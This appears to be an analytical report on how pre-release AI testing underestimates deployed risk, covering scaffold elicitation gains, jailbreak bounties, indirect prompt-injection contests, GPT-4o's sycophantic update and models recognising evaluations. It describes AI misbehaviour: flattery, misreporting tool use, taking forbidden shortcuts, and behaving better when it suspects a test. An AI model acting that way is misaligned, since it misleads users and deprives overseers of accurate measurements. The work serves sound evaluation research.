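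Poetiq probably had most of its scaffold ready before Gemini 3 Pro came out. It later used the system with GPT-5.2, without adjusting it specifically for that model, and reported a score of 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Since scaffolds carry over so easily, a developer can learn a lot before release by testing its new model with the best existing ones, just as it can test old jailbreaks.

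New models can also overtake old scaffolds. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) notes that Gemini 3 Pro, with no outside software, did far better than two well-known scaffolds that relied on earlier models. An elicitation gain may therefore give users only a temporary lead over what the next model can do by itself, but it still means the old model could do more than its test results showed.

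In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. In official tests that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But on the benchmark's first day, an outside team had announced a score of 36% using a scaffold for the older Claude Opus 4.6, in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. The team used 25 public games, which are easier than the private games behind the official scores, so part of the difference comes from the games and not from the scaffold.

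OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, less than a month after the GPT-5.6 system card, provides a cleaner comparison. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed a game's history when that history grew too long. With both settings on, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official tests. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports a nearly fivefold rise in the model's score, from 7.8% to 38.3%, but it may have compared results on different games.

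OpenAI tripled the score with two settings that were part of its ordinary programming interface, so the official test had measured a weaker system than customers could use. The official leaderboard excluded custom software on purpose, because people can write so much advice into it that the score reflects their intelligence as well as the model's. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but a test for dangerous capabilities is meant to find out what a determined user could achieve with the model, including with software that somebody else wrote.

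By late July, scaffolds had solved the public games completely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which scored 100% for $2,986. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score for Claude Opus 5 with a general-purpose toolkit. If that score is accurate, high scores don't require software built specially for these games.

### Gains on dangerous tasks

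Puzzles and games are harmless, so these gains matter for safety only if similar methods work on dangerous tasks. Refinement loops need a reliable way to check each attempt. Software can often check whether a cyberattack worked by detecting whether the target crashed, but testing a new toxin requires a laboratory. Large gains from scaffolds are therefore more likely in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry.

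An early example in cybersecurity came in 2024, when Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, gave publicly available language models a debugger, other tools and room to reason at length. On one of Meta's tests, which requires a model to make small programs crash, the top score rose from 5% to 100% with several attempts allowed. The programs were artificial and much simpler than a web browser, so the models were still far from able to attack real products on their own.

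In Anthropic's 2026 test on real browser flaws, prompting Mythos 5 to continue whenever it stopped early added only about 3%. Anthropic was already testing the model as an agent with tools, which may have left fewer easy improvements to find. But the small gain from this simple change doesn't rule out a larger one from a better scaffold.

### Rebuilding commercial games

In October 2026 the website decomp.dev announced it was closing. Its members decompiled video games, which means reconstructing a game's source code from the finished program. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter. A moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, but by October, Encounter wrote, anyone with an AI subscription could produce a version that worked at a basic level.

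Encounter gave better models, such as GPT-6 Astra, much of the credit for what looks like the public's discovery of an ability that testers missed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only the month before. These models were better at following complex instructions and at cross-referencing information about the original program, which is a change in M. Rebuilding games was also an unusual task that a standard set of coding tests might leave out, which is a change in T. Nobody has reported scores for one model with both an old method and a new one, so we can't measure an elicitation gain.

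People also contributed a good deal. Encounter said that AI speeds up the work significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Some AI users had a model complete projects that volunteers had partly finished. Others rushed out versions that barely worked. Someone could separate the model's contribution from the volunteers' by giving the same model two similar games, one with years of human notes and code and one with only the finished program. If the model did nearly as well on the second game, the ability would be mostly its own.

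The case suggests that testers can underestimate a model by testing it only on short, separate tasks. Decompilation consists of a huge number of small steps, and software can check each one by comparing the rebuilt code with the original program. A model that is only fairly good at each step can finish the whole job if it can keep retrying.

### The factoring records

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produce it when multiplied. For six years, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. Factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, with the work spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

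Two people broke the factoring record in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Neither record needed new mathematics. Lu and Weis used the same algorithm as the 2020 team and the same open-source program, which they adapted to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Lu's agents helped write the GPU code, adjust its settings and organize the computation, as kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The work took two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Lu estimated that he had made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best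 publicly known method. Without that improvement, the whole job would have cost about $3.3 million at the same prices.

Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's computation ran for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's prices, that much GPU time would cost roughly $900,000.

Skilled people supplied the goal, the method and the hardware. Lu had found a factor of another famous large number in 2019. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Peter Hall, 2026), a member of the 2020 team said that factoring Lu's number was "certainly feasible" and should need only about three times as much computation as the old record. The agents mainly did the programming. Coding benchmarks already measure that skill, so the records did not reveal a hidden ability to break codes.

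However, the labour was valuable, and getting it doesn't seem to have required one unusually gifted person. Lu published his technical account on September 9, about when Weis's ten-day computation must have started, so Weis probably had his own GPU version working before he could read Lu's account. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis said 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organizations with large collections of GPUs. A tester who asked only whether a model could invent a new attack on RSA would have correctly answered no, but would have missed that it could make a known attack much easier to carry out.

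The agents' uplift could be measured directly by comparing two equally skilled teams with the same hardware, one with the agents and one without. Without that comparison, the tenfold saving can only be attributed to Lu, his agents and the GPUs together.

### Allowing for later gains

Evaluators try to allow for the better methods that users will find after release. One way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task before release. If the model still fails after this training, users who can only prompt it will probably not get it to succeed. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that the model withheld in earlier tests. It is less useful for predicting what a new scaffold or a much larger computing budget might add.

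Developers can leave a margin by strengthening their safeguards while a model is still some way below the level they consider dangerous, then re-testing as methods improve. In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic planned new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It also planned tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Both companies planned to set their warning levels low enough to leave a buffer between tests.

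Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that these intervals left little margin. A single improvement equivalent to five times the training computation exceeds a fourfold interval and uses up most of a sixfold one, and an improvement equivalent to 20 times the training computation exceeds both. Testing every three months is also too slow to catch a scaffold like Poetiq's, which worked within two days, unless the developer has tried something similar before release.

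It is much harder to tell whether real gains have stayed inside developers' margins. Someone would have to take a model that fell short of a dangerous-capability threshold and repeat the same test a year later with the best methods then available. Mythos 5 would be a good candidate, because Anthropic found it hard to judge whether the model fell short of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The ARC-AGI results can't settle the question, because no safety threshold depends on solving puzzles, and ARC Prize doesn't convert the scores and costs it reports into training computation.

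## Public competitions and bug bounties

Organisers of competitions and bug bounties can count failed attacks as well as successful ones, so these events come closest to measuring what a crowd can find in an AI model. Two early examples, both from 2023, were the DEF CON exercise and HackAPrompt, an online contest in which people tried to write prompts that would override a model's instructions. Later events have tested stronger models and safeguards, and some organisers have published detailed results.

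### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers scan a user's messages and the model's answers. Before using them in its products, the company paid outsiders to attack a prototype. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405 of them, and about 183 took an active part. They had two months to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer.

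The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Only four answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour of searching. At that rate 50,000 hours would cost about $1 million, so a large company could afford far more search before release. A shortage of capable people might still limit the search, since fewer than half of those Anthropic invited took an active part.

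The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too cautious for everyday use. Anthropic then developed classifiers that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and it invited the public to attack a protected model from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, gives the results. Altogether, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. It had first offered prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to try harder.

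The two groups attacked different classifiers, and the public searched for longer, so the results don't show that the public found what the invited participants had missed. Even with identical classifiers, if a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average, a group that searches for 4,720 hours will find none about 62% of the time.

The demonstration was about as large as one week of the search imagined earlier, in which 12,000 people each spend an hour trying to get round a model's safeguards. Participants found one universal jailbreak. With only one discovery, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one every 40 weeks to five or six a week.

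### Contests on AI agents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan AI, which runs online red-teaming contests, has held large competitions to test for it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that AISI and several AI companies sponsored. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that allowed only planted instructions. An attack usually counted only if it worked and the agent's final answer gave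 the user no hint that anything had gone wrong.

| | Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Planted-instructions contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22, several of them unreleased | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants beat every model in both contests. In the first, planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. In the second, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, and against Gemini in all 37.

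The rates in the second contest don't show how often such attacks succeed in real life. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off any classifiers that normally protect their models. But each attack had only one chance to work, so the contest couldn't measure what an attacker might achieve by adapting to the agent's replies.

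### A few people do most of the searching

In the planted-instructions contest, the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, their success rate was about the same as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they made about 4,800 attempts each, while the others averaged about 80. They may still have been more skilled, since they may have spent more of their time on the hardest models.

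Some individuals contributed much more than their share. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. One person had written all the attacks in each of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Participation in Anthropic's demonstration was also uneven. Only 339 of the 13,960 users (2.4%) got past the first question, and they accounted for more than a third of all the hours and chats.

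The second premise of the asymmetry argument is that search after release is far larger than testing before it. Whether this is true therefore depends much more on the number of persistent attackers than on the number of users. If one user in a million were as persistent as the contest's top 50, OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1,200 such people. But a company that recruited a few dozen of them before release might find most of what a much larger crowd would.

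A group of participants can find attacks that a strong individual misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and studied 29 of its scenarios in detail. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, but at least one participant succeeded in each scenario. This fits the earlier evidence that software bounties benefit from new searchers.

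### How successes grow with attempts

For every model in the planted-instructions contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line as people made more attempts. Taken at face value, this suggests that the models had many flaws that were about equally hard to find, with no sign that attackers were running out of them.

The line is less alarming given how Dziemian and colleagues counted successes. They removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could add another success by changing a few words in a working attack. For several models, successes came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it. New scenarios in the second wave also gave participants new targets when they might have been exhausting the old ones. The earlier agent contest encouraged repetition too, since some of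 its prizes depended on how many successful attacks a participant produced.

Dziemian and colleagues later sorted the attempts into 27 partly overlapping strategies. A graph of when each strategy first worked on each model would be better evidence of whether new kinds of failure were running out than the published graph, which mainly shows that people who know how to beat a model can keep doing it.

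The time to a first success is easier to interpret, and it was much longer for Anthropic's classifiers than for most of the agents. In later bounties described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants tested an older and a newer design. Against the older one, they found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and these took an average of 27 hours each. Against the newer one, they found one, which took 100 hours.

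Cunningham and colleagues also counted attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions. There were 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, so the rate fell by about half. With so few discoveries, the drop could easily be luck. If the two designs were equally weak, the newer one would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

### Attacks that work on other models

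Under the second premise, searchers also share what they find. Sharing is more useful when an attack on one model works on others, and both Gray Swan contests tested whether attacks did by rerunning successful ones on different models.

Attacks that beat the strongest models were the most likely to work on others. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in 2025, and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

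These percentages are rough. An attack that had beaten a model once often failed when repeated on the same model, so some attacks that seemed not to transfer may have failed by chance. The contest could also inflate transfer, because participants who beat one model could adapt the attack for the next before submitting it.

A new model has some of these weaknesses too. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the planted-instructions contest, but 16% of the selected attacks succeeded against it without any new work, down from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks from the first contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which was in that contest.

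Testers can also use transfer if they choose the right attacks. Of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected, only 44 were originally made against Opus, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that tested a strong new model on the whole collection would mostly be trying attacks that had worked on weaker models. Attacks that had worked on the strongest existing models would be a much harder test.

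### Crowds, experts and automated search

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of the creators had reported that attacks on their defences almost never succeeded. Participants in the contest tested some of these defences and produced, for example, 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on another.

The crowd found weaknesses that the defences' creators had missed. The creators had mostly tried fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that adapted to each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. An experienced attacker with the same tools could have exposed many of the weaknesses before publication, without a crowd.

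People still did better than machines in the direct comparison. An automated search that could make up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in each. But the search ran only once on each scenario, while every participant who tried a scenario gave people another independent attempt. Nasr and colleagues think several separate runs would have helped the search considerably. Even with one run per scenario, it did better than two of the three people who attempted them all.

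Experts can also find what a crowd misses. In one bounty that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a small team of experts would fail too.

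None of the published contests cleanly tests whether the public finds what good pre-release testers have missed. A clean test would require experts and the public to search the same system separately for the same targets.

### Before or after release

Anthropic said it wanted to test its classifiers under realistic conditions, collect data and improve them before putting them into its products. A company that finds a weakness at this stage can fix it before it reaches customers. The first bounty also uncovered a mistake outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had worked only because the system kept sending an answer for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged it.

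OpenAI has used bounties to keep testing models that are already public. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for ChatGPT Agent, and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) both note that the company had already deployed the model being tested. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Testing began on September 16, the month after GPT-5 came out.

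OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 but asked only five questions. In July 2026 the company made this bounty an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward. Its announcement, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), doesn't say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had won, or because it wanted more people to try.

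To win the full prize for GPT-5.5, a participant had to find one prompt that worked on every question, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. A real attacker could use a different prompt for each question or build up to a request over several messages, so other kinds of attack might work even if nobody won.

### Objections to the rules

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to a similar rule in Anthropic's first bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that unlocked only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. By that standard the bounty did reveal gaps, because nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues think those reports were less serious than they look. Many of the best ones earned points by drawing out very long answers or by rewording a question until it seemed harmless, and the answers were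 often much less useful than an unprotected model's.

The dispute shows how much a competition's result depends on who decides what counts as a jailbreak. In the public demonstration, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic accepted only one jailbreak as universal and called another borderline. It published its reasons for the borderline case, including that the participant had fed the model parts of one answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers usually grade reports themselves under rules that outsiders can't see. A company that wants to advertise how well its model withstood testing has a reason to understate how serious a successful attack is.

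Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is secrecy. OpenAI's biological bounties cover all prompts, answers and findings with a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's equivalent programme requires participants to get the company's consent before discussing even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak too soon could help someone cause serious harm. They propose that researchers keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but be free to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or after a reasonable delay. They also want companies to accept reports all year round.

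Secrecy may also lead skilled people to search less. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many users of the forum Hacker News criticised its terms, and one who was interested in the work said that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". If the best attackers stay away, a bounty will make a model look safer than it is, and outsiders who do not know how many people took part or what they found cannot correct for this.

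### How well participants stand in for users

Contest participants have several advantages over someone attacking a public product. They know which answers or actions will count as a success, and nobody closes their accounts for trying. Anthropic's demonstration also graded each answer automatically, whereas a real attacker might learn whether instructions for a weapon were correct only by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and repair weaknesses as they were found.

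Participants also have much less time than a criminal, and being paid gives them different goals. If they are paid for any answer with half the detail an unprotected model would give, they have no reason to look for the rest. The scoring in Nasr and colleagues' contest rewarded short attacks, so participants had a reason to spend time shortening attacks that already worked. A criminal wouldn't care how long a prompt was and would keep going until the answer was good enough to use.

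The biggest difference between a contest and use after release is what people search for. All 13,960 users of Anthropic's demonstration were trying to get the model to answer the same eight questions, while users after release have far more varied aims. A contest can show how long safeguards protect against a danger the organisers already had in mind, but it reveals little about dangers they overlooked.

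Organisers can at least make the conditions more realistic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the planted-instructions contest several times, most recently in August 2026. By November it was also running a three-week public bounty on agents inside the software that companies use in their products. Participants in the bounty attack something much closer to what customers use, though they still know what they are looking for.

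## How testers' prompts differ from real use

A company that offers a bounty for jailbreaks about chemical weapons learns nothing from it about how the model treats someone who wants advice about a divorce. Recruiting more participants would not help, because none of them would ask for that advice. Extra testing time is also largely wasted if the company keeps testing the wrong things.

### Why more tests don't help

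Suppose testers sort conversations into kinds, and the model fails at rate f(c) in conversations of kind c. Let T(c) be that kind's share of the tests, and U(c) its share of real use. Then:

failure rate in tests = Σ T(c) f(c)

failure rate in use = Σ U(c) f(c)

The two rates differ by Σ [U(c) − T(c)] f(c) because the distributions T and U differ. The number of tests does not affect this difference. Running too few tests is a separate problem, which makes the measured rate uncertain without biasing it upward or downward.

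Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 2% of long ones, and long conversations make up 1% of tests but 20% of use. The expected failure rate in tests is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.12%. In use, it is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%, which is four times as high. With 10,000 tests, the measured rate could easily fall between 0.06% and 0.19% by chance. A million tests would narrow that range to about 0.11% to 0.13%, but the measured rate would still be about a quarter of the rate in use. Any forecast that assumes tests and use have the same mix of conversations will contain this error.

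Testers can correct the error if they know its cause. They could run 5,000 short conversations and 5,000 long ones, measure the two failure rates separately, and weight each rate by that kind of conversation's share of real use. The result would usually be within about 0.1 percentage points of the true rate of 0.48%. Tests therefore don't have to resemble real use, as long as testers cover every important kind of conversation and know how common each one is.

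Testers can't make this correction if their tests include no long conversations, because no weighting can recover a rate that nobody measured. They also won't make it if they don't suspect that length matters. Outside testers seldom know what share of real conversations are long, since users' conversations are private and usually only the developer can study them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

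In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this behaviour as a risk to people's mental health.

The update had done well in most of OpenAI's checks. The company's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health.

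Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of the experts who tested it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not made this an explicit part of the experts' testing, and no other pre-launch test tracked it. The company had to choose between a few people's impressions and the good results from all its other checks, and it released the update.

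The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

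People found this propensity through ordinary use of ChatGPT, without attacking the model. OpenAI says that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this kind of use had not been a primary focus. In the formula's terms, U had changed, and T had not changed enough to match it.

A mismatch in prompts can't be the whole explanation, however, because the people in the trial were real users asking their own questions. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comparisons between answers, and patterns of use. People often prefer agreeable answers, so a flattering model could do well on all of these unless someone also checked its answers for flattery. The same update had also added users' ratings to OpenAI's training signals, which the company thinks probably made the model more sycophantic. The trial therefore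 judged the model partly by a signal that had probably helped cause the problem.

The case supports the asymmetry argument less strongly than it first appears to, because a few testers sensed the problem before OpenAI released the model to its 500 million users. OpenAI admitted that launching was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

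### What real conversations look like

Outsiders can get some idea of ordinary use from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its users got free access to the models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their conversations released with identifying details removed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about two thirds of the conversations in a random sample had at most two messages from the user, and that in 3% the user only said hello.

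Red teamers vary widely in how they choose prompts. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises and found that members of the public with little time mostly tried easy attacks. Some kept testing one type of harm because it reliably produced bad answers, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts explored other risks in more detail.

One exercise produced a public set of 38,961 attacks for testing other models. Any gaps in what those attackers tried will carry over to later tests that rely on the set. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes cover only English, and that testers tend to examine a model by itself, although many people will use it inside another product.

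WildChat doesn't perfectly represent real use either. Its contributors knew that strangers might read what they wrote, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. It also contains few of the long tasks with tools that people now give to AI agents. In the example above, a tester who copied WildChat's mix of conversations might include too few long ones and repeat the original mistake.

### Rerunning old conversations on a new model

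A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by building its tests from conversations that users have already had. OpenAI's researchers call their version deployment simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They remove identifying details from recent conversations with an existing model, pick a random user message in each, and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply. Other AI models then grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use, which the researchers can check after release by grading real conversations in the same way.

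They tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They had improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out, so these were not quite pre-release forecasts.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven, about what guessing would achieve. Both sets of prompts came from users, and OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests draw on real traffic. But selecting prompts because they once caused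 trouble makes them unrepresentative of real use, even if every prompt is genuine.

The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates across three models (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could have done about as well overall by assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when developers most need a warning.

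The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find out why, they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users, so that the prompts matched exactly. The largest errors mostly remained, because the simulated software differed from the real product. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. T and U therefore have to describe the model's tools and surroundings as well as users' prompts.

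Surroundings are hardest to reproduce for agents, because they read files, run programs and visit websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier responses, and read-only access to some online services. A judge model then compared a real record with an imitation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without those aids.

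Outside researchers can run a cruder version of this test on WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat for three GPT-5 models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the WildChat forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for agentic misbehaviour, such as misrepresenting how much work the model had finished, as for other categories.

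If OpenAI had used this method on the GPT-4o update, the sample would probably have included many people asking for personal advice. To detect the sycophancy, OpenAI would still have had to grade the replies for it or find it while searching for new kinds of misbehaviour.

The method also covers only what people did with an earlier model. A more capable model attracts new uses, and an attacker changes the next prompt after a refusal, whereas the prompts in a recorded conversation are fixed. Even OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats. Someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a setting that keeps the conversation out of such a sample. Williams and colleagues add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and they still recommend separate tests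 for rare and severe failures.

### When a model recognizes a test

The formulas assumed that a model fails equally often in a given kind of conversation whether it is in a test or in use. That assumption is false if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in them. Weighting the results correctly would not help, because the failure rates measured in tests would be wrong for real use.

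Williams and colleagues used two measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete records of the model's work and identify which came from tests. They also checked how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

| Source of the record | Share that the readers called a test | Share in which the model mentioned an alignment test |
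|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% |

The readers usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations they mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Deployment simulation largely removes these clues. But newer models may notice subtler clues, so the low figures for GPT-5.2 might not hold for its successors.

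Late in 2026, some models almost always considered whether they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases in one test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

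A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act any differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure the influence on Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell which way to correct the test results.

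Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognize a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organization Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to elicit one. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

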